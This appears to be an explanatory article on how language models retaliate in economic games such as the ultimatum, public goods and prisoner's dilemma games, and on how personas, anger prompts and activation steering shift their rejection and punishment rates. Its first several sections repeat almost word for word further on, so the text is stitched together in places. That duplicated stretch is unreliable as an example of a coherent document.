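# How persona, emotion and framing prompts change retaliation by language models

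## What counts as retaliation by a language model, and how is it measured?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play the bargaining games that economists use to study fairness in people. In several of these games, a player can give up some of its own earnings to hurt another player who behaved unfairly, and language models sometimes do so. Retaliation here means imposing a loss on another player because of what that player did, and it is costly when the retaliator also takes a loss. Researchers have counted how often models retaliate after being given personalities, names or nationalities, after being told that they are angry, or when the language or the sums of money change. The rate can depend heavily on the wording of the instructions.

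### One trial, as the model receives it

The simplest of these games is the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues first ran with people in 1982. One player, the proposer, proposes how to split a sum of money. The other, the responder, can accept the split or reject it, and if they reject it, both players get nothing.

A language model receives the game as a short text prompt. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a page headed with the name of the game and the role of responder. Below the heading were four numbered points: another participant has received 100 tokens with real monetary value; that participant offers you, say, 20 of them; if you accept, you get 20 and the proposer keeps 80; if you reject, you both get 0. The prompt ended with the question "Do you accept or reject this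 offer?" and the model had to pick one. The researchers ran this for offers from 10 to 90 tokens in steps of five.

The prompt is everything the model reads before it answers. It usually begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever deploys the model. A persona is a character, personality or demographic identity that the prompt tells the model to adopt. Personas can change a model's behavior a lot. Llama began to accept offers at around 30 tokens when it had no particular personality, but accepted offers as low as 10 with an altruistic persona.

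A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, and a program then picks a word using those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls this choice. At 0 the program always picks the most likely word, and at 1 it follows the model's probabilities. For each offer, Fan and colleagues ran 40 copies of Llama that differed only in ID number, at a temperature of 0.5, and recorded the share that accepted. A rejection rate of 30% therefore means that 12 of 40 runs of the same model produced "Reject", not that 30% of a group of models are vengeful.

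In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro at temperature 0, with a thousand agents per condition. Without a persona, all three models accepted nearly any offer above 20 coins out of 100. The researchers contrast these flat curves with human acceptance, which rises gradually as offers improve. But a thousand runs of the same prompt at temperature 0 should give more or less the same answer, so there was no reason to expect a gradual curve. The informative result is the offer at which the models switch from rejecting to accepting.

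Researchers can also measure retaliation without sampling responses. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) wrote a scene in which Mr. Wagner has $10 and offers Ms. Huang $4. The scene stops just before her decision, and they recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to "accept" and "reject". This measures the model's prediction about Ms. Huang, whereas Fan and colleagues addressed the model itself as "you".

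Researchers can also change a model's behavior by editing its activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model runs. In activation steering, they add to those numbers a direction that stands for some concept, such as anger or altruism. Fan and colleagues found their direction by training a simple classifier (a "probe") to tell apart the activations behind accepted offers and rejected ones. Steering replaces h, the activations at layer 48 of Llama's 80 layers, with h + λŵ, where ŵ is the classifier's weights scaled to length one and λ is a number the researchers choose. By varying λ, they could shift the point at which Llama starts accepting across a range from about 30 to 60 tokens, without changing the prompt.

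Fan and colleagues oddly count accepting an offer as "high altruism" and rejecting it as "low altruism". Someone who studies punishment would describe these choices quite differently. If the responder rejects an offer of 20 tokens out of 100, the responder loses 20 and the proposer loses 80, and a purely selfish responder has no reason to give up the 20.

### What to count in each game

In the ultimatum game, the measure of retaliation is how often a model rejects low offers. This rate has to be compared with how often the model rejects fair offers, because a model that rejects every offer isn't retaliating.

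*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes a human rejection as a costly punishment by which responders enforce fairness norms, and argues that a machine's rejection lacks this social meaning. This objection to applying the word "retaliation" to machines has some merit, since a model like Llama is never paid its winnings and has nothing real at stake. The experiments can therefore call a rejection costly only in the sense that it lowers the payoff the game's rules assign to the model. Counting rejections can't show whether the model has any deeper reason for its choice.

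In **third-party punishment**, an observer with no personal grievance watches someone divide money and can pay to reduce that person's earnings. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on a version in which two players earn 30 points together and one of them divides the points, from 15:15 to 20:10. The observer has 10 points and can either do nothing or pay that trial's price, from 0 to 9 points, to cut the divider's earnings to zero. The other player receives nothing extra either way. Six possible divisions and ten possible prices make 60 trials, each with a new pair of strangers. The system prompt contains the rules, and a new game prompt describes each division.

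The measure here is the punishment rate, meaning the share of trials in which the observer pays up. Some details of the design limit what the rate can show:

- In one trial out of ten the price is zero, so punishing is free and tells us nothing about willingness to bear a cost.
- The penalty is all or nothing. A model can't respond to a 16:14 split with a slap on the wrist.
- In the main study every model agent carries a persona copied from a real participant, with age, gender and scores on five psychological scales, so the headline rates don't show default behaviour. The researchers did run a separate comparison without personas.

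They used temperature 1, and a check at temperature 0 gave similar results.

**The public goods game with punishment** has more players and more rounds. In the version by Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, four players each receive 20 tokens per round for ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. The group as a whole therefore gains 1.6 tokens for each one contributed, while the contributor gets back only 0.4. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, write the general payoff for a player who starts with e tokens and contributes c. With m for the multiplier and N for the number of players, it is

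e − c + m × (sum of all contributions) / N.

Contributing one more token changes a player's own payoff by m/N − 1, which is negative whenever m is smaller than N. In Teo's game, each player ends the round with 32 tokens if everybody contributes everything and with 20 if nobody contributes, but a player still earns most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

In the punishment stage, which follows the contributions, each player sees what the others gave and can assign them punishment points. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and removes 3 from the target. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that this creates a second dilemma, because everyone benefits if free riders are punished, but each player would rather somebody else paid for it.

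The total amount of punishment is a poor measure of retaliation in this game because it doesn't show who was punished. One of two better measures Teo uses is the targeting slope, which relates the punishment a player receives to that player's contribution. A negative slope means that low contributors are punished more, which is what retaliation against free riding would look like. In Teo's tests of Qwen 2.5 models, the slope was −0.25 for the 32-billion-parameter model and +0.62 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the smaller model mostly punished high contributors. It did so even in the first round, before anyone had punished anyone, which makes its behavior hard to interpret as retaliation. Teo warns that the slope is unstable across model sizes and wordings.

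The other measure is the correlation between the punishment a player receives in one round and the punishment it gives in the next. This correlation was between −0.13 and +0.12 at every size, which Teo takes as a sign that the models don't retaliate. I would put less weight on it because the prompt states that targets will not learn who punished them. A model could therefore retaliate only by punishing other players at random, so the near-zero correlation is better evidence against indiscriminate retaliation than against retaliation in general.

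**The repeated prisoner's dilemma** is the most popular of the four games and the easiest to misread. In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. They play ten rounds, and before each one the prompt lists all the moves so far.

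Affonso ran 25 models and found overall cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates don't measure retaliation, because a model can defect because its partner just did, because it never cooperates with anyone, or because it has noticed that its partner can be exploited. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* gives an example of exploitation.

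## What counts as retaliation by a language model, and how is it measured?

Retaliation in a game means imposing a loss on another player because of what that player did. It is costly when the retaliator also loses by it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play the bargaining games that economists use to study fairness in people. In several of these games, a player can give up some of its own earnings to hurt another player who behaved unfairly, and language models sometimes do so. How often they do can depend heavily on the wording of the instructions. Researchers have given models personalities, names and nationalities, told them that they are angry, and changed the language or the sums of money, then counted how often the models retaliated.

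### One trial, as the model receives it

The simplest of these games is the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues first ran with people in 1982. One player, the proposer, proposes how to split a sum. The other, the responder, either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing.

Researchers present the game to a language model as a short text. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a page headed with the name of the game and the role of responder. Below the heading were four numbered points: another participant has received 100 tokens with real monetary value; that participant offers you, say, 20 of them; if you accept, you get 20 and the proposer keeps 80; if you reject, you both get 0. The page ended with the question "Do you accept or reject this offer?" and the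 model had to pick one. The researchers repeated this for offers from 10 to 90 tokens in steps of five.

The prompt is everything a model reads before it answers. It usually includes a system prompt, the standing instructions that whoever deploys the model puts before the conversation. A persona is a character, personality or demographic identity that the prompt assigns to the model. Personas can greatly change which offers a model accepts. Llama began to accept offers at around 30 tokens when it had no particular personality, but it accepted offers as low as 10 with an altruistic persona.

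A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, and a program then draws from those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At 0 the program always takes the most likely word, and at 1 it follows the model's own probabilities. Fan and colleagues ran 40 copies of Llama per offer at a temperature of 0.5, with little more than an ID number to tell the copies apart, and recorded the share that accepted. A rejection rate of 30% therefore means that 12 of 40 draws from the same model came out as "Reject", and it shouldn't be read as the share of vengeful individuals in a population.

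Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro at temperature 0. Without a persona, all three accepted nearly any offer above 20 coins out of 100, and the researchers contrast these flat curves with the gradual rise in human acceptance as offers improve. But at temperature 0, a thousand agents that read the same prompt should give more or less the same answer, so a gradual curve was very unlikely. The informative result is the offer at which the models switch from rejecting to accepting.

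Researchers can also measure rejection without sampling the model's answers. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) uses a scene in which Mr. Wagner has $10 and offers Ms. Huang $4. The scene stops just before her decision, and the paper records the probabilities that the model assigned to "accept" and "reject". This measures the model's prediction about Ms. Huang, whereas Fan and colleagues addressed the model itself as "you".

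Researchers can also change a model's behavior without changing the prompt, using activation steering. While a model runs, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Steering adds to those numbers a direction that stands for some concept, such as anger or altruism. Fan and colleagues found one such direction by training a simple classifier (a "probe") to tell apart the activations behind accepted and rejected offers. They replaced h, the activations at layer 48 of Llama's 80 layers, with h + λŵ, where ŵ is the classifier's weights scaled to length one and λ sets the size of the change. By varying λ, they could shift the point at which Llama starts accepting offers across a range from about 30 to 60 tokens.

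Fan and colleagues count accepting an offer as "high altruism" and rejecting one as "low altruism". These labels are odd, and someone who studies punishment would describe the same choices quite differently. A responder who rejects 20 tokens out of 100 gives up those 20 and deprives the proposer of 80, which a purely selfish player has no reason to do.

### What to count in each game

In the ultimatum game, the measure of retaliation is how often a model rejects low offers. This rate is only meaningful when compared with the rejection rate for fair offers, because a model that rejects every offer isn't retaliating.

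*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes a human rejection as a costly punishment by which responders enforce fairness norms, and argues that a machine's rejection lacks this social meaning. This objection to calling it retaliation has some merit. Llama doesn't receive the tokens it wins, so in these experiments a rejection is costly only in the sense that it lowers the payoff the game's rules assign to the model. Counting rejections can't show whether they mean anything beyond that.

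In a third-party punishment game, an observer with no personal grievance watches someone divide money and can pay to reduce that person's earnings. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on a version in which two players earn 30 points together and one of them divides the points, with splits from 15:15 to 20:10. The observer has 10 points and can either accept the division or pay that trial's price, between 0 and 9 points, to cut the divider's earnings to zero. The other player receives nothing extra either way. Six possible divisions and ten possible prices make 60 trials, each with a new pair of strangers. The system prompt contains the rules, and a new game prompt describes each division.

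The measure here is the punishment rate, the share of trials in which the observer pays up. In one trial out of ten the price is zero, so punishing is free and shows nothing about willingness to bear a cost. The penalty is also all or nothing, which means a model can't answer a 16:14 split with a slap on the wrist. And in the main study every model agent carries a persona copied from a real participant, with age, gender and scores on five psychological scales, so the headline rates don't show default behaviour. (Liu and colleagues did run a separate comparison without personas.)

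The public goods game with punishment has more players and more rounds. In the version by Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, four players each receive 20 tokens per round for ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. The group as a whole therefore gets back 1.6 tokens for each one contributed, while the contributor gets back only 0.4. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, give the general payoff for a player who starts with e tokens and contributes c. With m for the multiplier and N for the number of players, it is

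e − c + m × (sum of all contributions) / N.

Each extra token a player contributes changes their own payoff by m/N − 1, which is a loss whenever m is smaller than N. In Teo's game, a player earns most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, yet each player ends the round with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 20 if no one contributes.

After contributing, players enter a punishment stage, where each sees what the others gave and can assign them punishment points. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and removes 3 from the target. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that this creates a second dilemma, because everyone benefits if free riders are punished, but each player would rather someone else paid for it.

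Total punishment is a poor measure of retaliation in this game because it doesn't show who was punished. Teo uses a targeting slope, which relates the punishment a player receives to that player's contribution. A negative slope means that low contributors are punished more, as one would expect from retaliation against free riding. Among the Qwen 2.5 models Teo ran, the 32-billion-parameter model had a slope of −0.25. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had a slope of +0.62, so it mostly punished high contributors. It did this even in the first round, before anyone had been punished, so its behavior is hard to interpret as retaliation. Teo warns that the slope is unstable across model sizes and wordings.

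Teo also correlates the punishment a player receives in one round with the punishment it deals out in the next. The correlation lay between −0.13 and +0.12 at every size, which Teo takes as a sign that the models don't retaliate. That conclusion is a bit strong, because the prompt states that targets will not learn who punished them. A model could only have retaliated without knowing who had punished it, so the result is evidence against indiscriminate retaliation but provides little evidence about retaliation against a known punisher.

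The repeated prisoner's dilemma is probably the easiest of the four games to misread. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) uses a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The players play ten rounds, and before each one the prompt lists the moves so far.

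Affonso ran 25 models and found overall cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates don't isolate retaliation. A model can defect because its partner just did, because it never cooperates with anyone, or because it has identified a partner it can exploit. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) gives an example of exploitation. In round 14 against an opponent that always cooperates, the model's reasoning identifies the opponent as that type, and its probability of defecting then rises sharply.

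Retaliation is measured as the chance that a model defects right after its partner defected. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) define it this way in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, and call it forgiveness when a player cooperates instead. This chance needs to be compared with the chance of defecting after the partner cooperated. Otherwise GPT-5 Nano, which cooperates less than 2.7% of the time in every round whatever its opponent does, would score as a nearly perfect retaliator. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) lists a model's chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, as a kind of fingerprint. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) measures a "retaliatory rate" only against opponents that defect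 at random. These opponents give the model plenty of defections to react to, but a model that only maximizes its points should defect against them in every round anyway.

Any single defection in the prisoner's dilemma could reflect either spite or greed. Defecting always gives the higher payoff in the current round, and its only downside is that it may destroy later cooperation. In the other three games, retaliation nearly always lowers the retaliator's own payoff immediately.

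### Why the threat to reject should be empty

Standard game theory predicts no retaliation in the ultimatum game. Suppose a responder who cares only about money announces that it will reject any offer below 50 out of 100. If the proposer believes this, its best reply is to offer 50, and neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Economists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. But if the proposer offers 10 anyway, the responder accepts, because rejecting the offer would leave it with nothing.

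Subgame perfection rules out equilibria of this sort. It requires each player's strategy to be a best reply from every point in the game onward, including points that play would never reach if everyone followed their strategies. The analysis starts from the last move and works backward. The responder accepts any positive offer and is indifferent to an offer of zero. The proposer foresees this and offers the smallest coin. The threat to reject is not credible, because carrying it out would leave the responder worse off. In people, anger may make the threat credible, since an angry responder might reject the offer no matter how much money they lose.

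By the same backward reasoning, selfish players neither punish nor cooperate in the other games. The observer in third-party punishment has no later round to protect, so they never spend anything to punish. In the last round of a public goods game, punishing gains the punisher nothing, so nobody punishes and therefore nobody contributes, and the same then holds for every earlier round. In a prisoner's dilemma of known length, both players defect in the last round and therefore in every round before it.

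People don't play like this, and models vary widely. Human cooperation in the last round of such games typically settles between 10 and 20%, according to Affonso. In Affonso's data, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 54% through round nine and then dropped to zero. That drop shows defection without retaliation, so last-round rates shouldn't go into a measure of retaliation. Some designs avoid the problem by hiding when the game will end. In one of Singh and colleagues' settings, the game has a 5% chance of stopping after each round. With no known last round, a threat to defect later can be credible even between selfish players.

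### A responder who dislikes unfairness

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people reject money because they care about the gap between their payoff and the other player's, as well as the amount they receive. In their model, a player's utility is its own payoff, minus α times the gap if the other player has more, or minus β times the gap if the other player has less. α measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and β measures how much it dislikes being ahead.

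Take a pie of 10 and an offer s below 5. If the responder accepts, it has s and the proposer has 10 − s, which leaves a gap of 10 − 2s. The utility of accepting is

s − α(10 − 2s).

Rejecting gives both players zero, with no gap, so its utility is 0. The responder rejects when the first number is negative, which happens when

s < 10α / (1 + 2α).

The threshold is 2.5 when α = 0.5, 3.33 when α = 1, and 4 when α = 2. It stays below 5 however large α gets, so the responder always accepts an equal split. Rejecting an offer below the threshold is this responder's best reply, so the threat to reject is subgame perfect if the proposer knows the responder's preferences.

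The threshold is a fixed share of the pie, at 25%, 33% and 40% for the three values of α. Multiplying every payoff by a thousand should not change which shares a responder with a constant α rejects.

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses the formula in reverse, estimating α from the lowest offer, s, that a model accepts more than half the time. For a pie of 10, α = s / (10 − 2s). Llama's switch at about 30 tokens out of 100 would correspond to an α of 0.75, and a switch at 20 coins to an α of 0.33. These estimates are coarse when offers come in whole numbers. A responder that rejects 2 out of 10 and accepts 3 could have any α between 0.33 and 0.75.

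*Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) combines the Fehr-Schmidt formula with a moral motive, in which players ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do. This motive makes proposers more generous, but when α is zero the rejection threshold stays at zero however strong the motive is, so in that model this kind of morality can't produce rejections on its own. The formula includes only payoffs, not who caused them. A Fehr-Schmidt responder would therefore reject 2 out of 10 just as readily if a coin toss had determined the offer, and rejecting the result of a coin toss isn't retaliation. A clean test for retaliation would have a random device make the same low offers and check whether rejections fall.

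### What people do, and why a model might copy it

Proposers offer much more than the selfish prediction. Affonso cites a meta-analysis of 37 ultimatum studies in which people offered an average of 40% of the pie. According to *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish, 2022), responders almost always accept an even split and often reject offers below 30%, presumably to retaliate for unfair treatment. Bad moods make people reject offers more often. Human acceptance climbs gradually as offers rise, as one would expect if people have different thresholds. If everyone had the same α, it would jump from 0 to 100% at a single offer.

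Language models learn from human writing, which includes many accounts of people refusing insulting offers and textbooks explaining that people do this. Aher and colleagues think the models they used had almost certainly seen descriptions of the classic experiments. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) raises a similar suspicion, that human-like mood effects in the ultimatum game may come from training text. Prompts that name the game can make recitation more likely. Fan and colleagues name the ultimatum game in theirs, and Singh and colleagues name the prisoner's dilemma. Affonso's prompt instead calls the moves "Option J" and "Option F".

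Still, a model can be trained on descriptions of the human pattern without reproducing it. In the tests by Aher and colleagues, the largest OpenAI model matched the human acceptance curve closely, while smaller ones accepted good and bad offers at the same rate. The three newer models that Kitadai and colleagues ran without personas accepted almost any offer above a fifth of the total, though their training data must have described the ultimatum game many times.

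## Does telling a model it is angry make it punish more?

Almost every model that researchers have tested rejects more offers in the ultimatum game when told that it is angry. It is less clear whether the extra rejections are punishment, because GPT-3.5 with an anger prompt turned down even offers of nearly all the money, which gave it little reason to punish the other player.

In emotion induction by prompt, the researcher adds a sentence or two saying that the model feels an emotion or describing events that would cause it, without changing the rules of the game. An "angry" model here is one whose prompt says it is angry.

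### The first test, on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Mozikov, Severin and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this kind in *The Good, the Bad, and the Hulk-like GPT* (June 2024). They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, with five emotions (anger, sadness, happiness, disgust and fear). They wrote three versions of each emotion, which differ in where the emotion comes from.

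The first version of the anger prompt gives no reason for the anger: "Also, now you are angry, which can affect your choices." In the second, the model has just discovered that the other player blatantly plagiarized its ideas. In the third, the plagiarist is a different colleague, and the prompt states that this colleague is not the person splitting the money. The second and third versions also state that the model feels extremely angry and that this can affect its choices, so all three name the emotion and hint that it should influence what the model does.

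Varying the source of the anger is a good idea. A responder that rejects an offer because somebody else stole its ideas is taking its anger out on a bystander rather than retaliating.

The model then received a proposed split and had to answer "ACCEPT" or "REJECT". The researchers set the temperature to 0 and repeated each experiment five times. They also varied how the prompt described the other player (as a colleague, another person or an opponent) and whether the model had to write out its reasoning before answering.

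With no emotion in the prompt, GPT-3.5 accepted offers more often as they improved. When told it was angry, it rejected every offer, even those that gave it almost the whole sum, and the source of the anger made no difference. Disgust had nearly the same effect, although GPT-3.5 still accepted about 20% of fair offers. Sadness and fear lowered acceptance less, and happiness raised it.

GPT-4 was much steadier. With no emotion in the prompt, it accepted every offer of at least 20% of the sum and half of the offers at 10%. Anger lowered its acceptance more than any other emotion, but it accepted every offer above half in every emotional state. Disgust, fear and sadness hardly changed its answers.

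When told it was angry, GPT-3.5 rejected 100% of both low and fair offers. The gap between those two rates, which would indicate retaliation, was therefore zero, and the anger prompt had erased any sign that the model was responding to how the proposer behaved. GPT-4, given the anger prompt, rejected only offers of half or less, which is where one would expect a punisher's rejections to fall. I would not treat these results as a strong and a weak version of the same effect.

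The source of the anger did affect GPT-3.5's choices in the dictator game, where one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. As the player dividing the money, GPT-3.5 gave away less when the other player had caused its anger and more when an outsider had. So the model could use information about who was to blame. As a responder, it was already rejecting every offer, so the source of the anger could not make it reject more.

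GPT-4 normally split the money equally in the dictator game. It gave less when the other player had made it angry or when the prompt gave no reason for the anger, but it still split equally when an outsider had caused the anger. This looks more like retaliation, but it costs GPT-4 nothing, because a dictator who gives less keeps more. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, anger led to more defection in almost every condition, particularly when the other player had caused it, but defecting also earns a player more within each round.

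### Why turn down 90 out of 100?

The Fehr-Schmidt formula from the previous section can explain why a responder rejects a stingy offer. It can't explain what angry GPT-3.5 did. Take a pie of 10 and an offer of 9. The responder would be ahead by 8, so its dislike of being behind (α) plays no role, and the utility of accepting is

9 − 8β.

This is negative only if β, the dislike of being ahead, exceeds 1.125. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is below 1, because a player with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar to be a dollar less ahead. A Fehr-Schmidt responder also always accepts an equal split, so no values of α and β produce one who rejects every offer.

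Spite is little better as an explanation. *Social preferences or moral concerns* proves that, for the family of preferences it considers, a responder sets a positive rejection threshold if and only if it has some degree of spite. But the responder accepts offers above that threshold. To reject 95 tokens out of 100 to deprive the proposer of the other 5, a responder would have to value each token the proposer loses at more than 19 of its own.

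A grudge about the plagiarism could explain rejecting even generous offers in the second version of the prompt, though the responder would be giving up an absurd amount for revenge. It doesn't explain the rejections in the first and third versions, where the proposer has done nothing wrong and GPT-3.5 still rejected every offer.

The most likely explanation is that the model was acting out the word "angry". The model is told that it is angry and that this can affect its choices, and it must answer "ACCEPT" or "REJECT", of which "REJECT" sounds much angrier. It could pick the answer an angry character would give without taking the offer into account, which would explain why neither the size of the offer nor the source of the anger mattered.

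*Sparks of Rationality* includes a reasoning trace in which a model bases its answer on how an angry person would behave. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before it answers, to pretend to be angry, and then asked whether it preferred $20 or $30. The trace begins by noting that the user wants the model to pretend. It then considers that $30 is more money but might not fit the anger, and settles on "Indifferent" because an angry person wouldn't care. The question involved nobody to punish and nothing to be angry about. This is only one example, and the model also wavered at length when it was given no emotion, before choosing the $30.

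Mozikov and colleagues also print a transcript from Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game in which the players earn money only if they choose the same option. Matching on J pays the model $10 and its partner $7, and matching on F pays the model $7 and its partner $10. GPT-3.5, told it was angry at a plagiarizing partner, opened with F and explained that it did so "to punish the coplayer for plagiarizing my ideas." F was a poor way to punish the partner, because it is the option the partner prefers. Both players got nothing that round because the partner had picked J. From the next round on, the model's explanations were about maximizing its earnings, and they soon stopped mentioning the plagiarism.

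In the ultimatum game, GPT-3.5 accepted more offers under negative emotions when it had to explain its decision before giving it. The increase was mainly in offers of more than half, which were the oddest ones to reject. Under anger, acceptance also rose but stayed far below the level that would maximize the model's payoff. In the dictator game, anger no longer affected GPT-4 when it wrote out its reasoning, and it went back to an equal split.

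Reasoning does not always protect models from emotional prompts. In *Sparks of Rationality*, models with reasoning switched on made more consistent choices, but the prompted emotions also shifted their decisions more reliably. With fear in the prompt, the smaller Qwen3-4B never chose to gamble, however good the odds were. Steering the model's activations toward an emotion produced milder shifts. More relevant here, the same model assigned harsher punishments in short legal cases when angry, though it had nothing to lose by punishing someone in a story. The paper's ultimatum test used sadness and disgust rather than anger, and both increased rejections of unfair offers.

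### Does the effect hold in other models?

*EAI*, a follow-up by Mozikov, Severin and colleagues in the NeurIPS 2024 proceedings, extended the test to eleven models. The additions include GPT-4o, two Claude 3 models, two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and GigaChat, which is trained mainly on Russian. Anger lowered the responder's acceptance rate in all eleven models in English and in all six also tested in Russian. Disgust also lowered it in every case, while fear, happiness and sadness had mixed effects.

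Further tests in Arabic, Chinese and German covered the three sources of anger, and all but two results went in the same direction as the earlier ones. GPT-4 in Arabic accepted more offers when an outsider had caused the anger, and OpenChat, a small open model, accepted more in German when the prompt gave no source for the anger.

These results mostly consist of arrows that show the direction of each effect, so they don't reveal whether anger moved Claude 3 Opus by two points or by sixty. For GPT-3.5, the researchers report five repeated runs with actual rates, averaged over all offers:

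| Emotion in the prompt | Mean acceptance | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 62% | 62–63% |
| None | 32% | 26–47% |
| Fear | 24% | 21–31% |
| Sadness | 15% | 14–17% |
| Disgust | 5% | 4–9% |
| Anger | 0.1% | 0–0.3% |

The effect of the anger prompt is far larger than the variation between runs, and it persisted when the temperature changed. When told it was angry, GPT-3.5 accepted no more than 2.3% of offers at any setting tested.

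The baseline is less reliable. With no emotion prompt, GPT-3.5's acceptance rate ranged from 26% to 47% across five runs with identical settings, and the paper's main comparison reports 47%, the same as the highest run. The other models' baselines may be just as unstable. Averaging over all offers also hides whether the extra rejections fell on stingy or generous offers. If the offers listed in the appendix (20, 40, 60, 80, 95 and 100% of the sum) are the responder's shares and appeared equally often, two thirds of them were above half. In that case, GPT-3.5 must have rejected some very good offers even without an emotion prompt.

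Mozikov and colleagues conclude that a model's response to emotional prompts depends on its size, its alignment training (the tuning that makes a model helpful and safe), and the main language of its training data. Large models with more alignment training, such as GPT-4, stayed closer to rational play. GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 responded more as people do. They describe size and alignment training as "deeply intertwined", and their experiments can't separate the effects of the two. GPT-4, for example, differs from GPT-3.5 in both, and probably in its training data too.

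Anger also lowered acceptance in English for OpenChat, which the researchers describe as unaligned and uncensored, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on heavy alignment training. The two Llama 2 models share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, and anger shifted both in the same direction. Size and alignment training may therefore affect how strongly a model reacts to the word "angry", but neither determines whether it reacts.

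The evidence on language is about how closely models resembled people across all five emotions and several roles. GPT-3.5 resembled people fairly well in English and poorly in Russian, while GigaChat did better in Russian. Command R+, which was built to be multilingual, did worse than models with one dominant language. For an angry responder, though, the main training language did not visibly change the direction of the effect.

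A result from outside the games supports the idea that models act out the emotion. Mozikov and colleagues also asked the models to label everyday actions as "wrong" or "not wrong". Under negative emotions, both Llama 2 models got better at recognizing bad actions and worse at recognizing acceptable ones, because they tended to call everything wrong. As with rejecting every offer, the emotion pushed the model toward the negative answer, and the content of the question had much less influence.

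### Angry buyers in 2026

Few researchers have repeated the anger test in bargaining with newer models. The closest study is *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, August 2026), in which a buyer and a seller, both run by the same model, haggled over the prices of 350 real products, from groceries to real estate. Each side independently received one of five emotions or none. The five models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, so the study is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

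Angry buyers reached a deal in 0.39% of negotiations, compared with 15.33% for neutral buyers and 28.91% for happy ones. They also gave up sooner, after about 6 turns on average instead of 11. The pattern held in all five models, including DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason before it answers.

Besides naming the emotion, the prompt in this study told angry agents to "Respond firmly; resist aggressive discount requests; reinforce value," which doesn't suit a buyer, who is the one asking for the discount. Luca and colleagues also ran a version with the emotion alone. In that version, averaged over the sellers' emotions, angry buyers closed about 0.4% of deals, neutral buyers 15% and happy buyers 29%, so the extra instruction wasn't responsible for the angry buyers' low rate.

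But these results measure punishment imperfectly. In half of the negotiations, the buyer's budget was only 80% of the seller's cost, so no valid deal existed and walking away was correct. If nearly all the deals came from the other half, neutral buyers closed roughly 30% of the possible deals and angry buyers less than 1%. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each of the buyer's replies as an acceptance, a rejection or a counteroffer, and it may have misclassified some angry haggling as rejection.

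Even so, the sellers' behavior makes the rejections hard to interpret as retaliation. Sellers facing an angry buyer cut the price by an average of 12.7% of the retail price per round, about twice as fast as with a neutral buyer. A buyer who wanted to punish a greedy seller should become more willing to buy as the price falls, but the angry buyers mostly left without a deal. GPT-3.5 had similarly rejected good and bad offers alike two years earlier.

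### Anger without the word "angry"

If models are acting out the word "angry", anger that the prompt never names should have a weaker effect. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (July 2026), Ho, Zhu and colleagues asked a model to imagine a scene that would provoke a given emotion without mentioning the emotion, then put that scene into the conversation as the model's own account. To check that this worked, they asked the models to rate how pleasant and how intense the resulting feeling was. The ratings for anger were clearly different from neutral and formed the tightest cluster of the four emotions. This only shows that the models recognized what kind of scene they had written.

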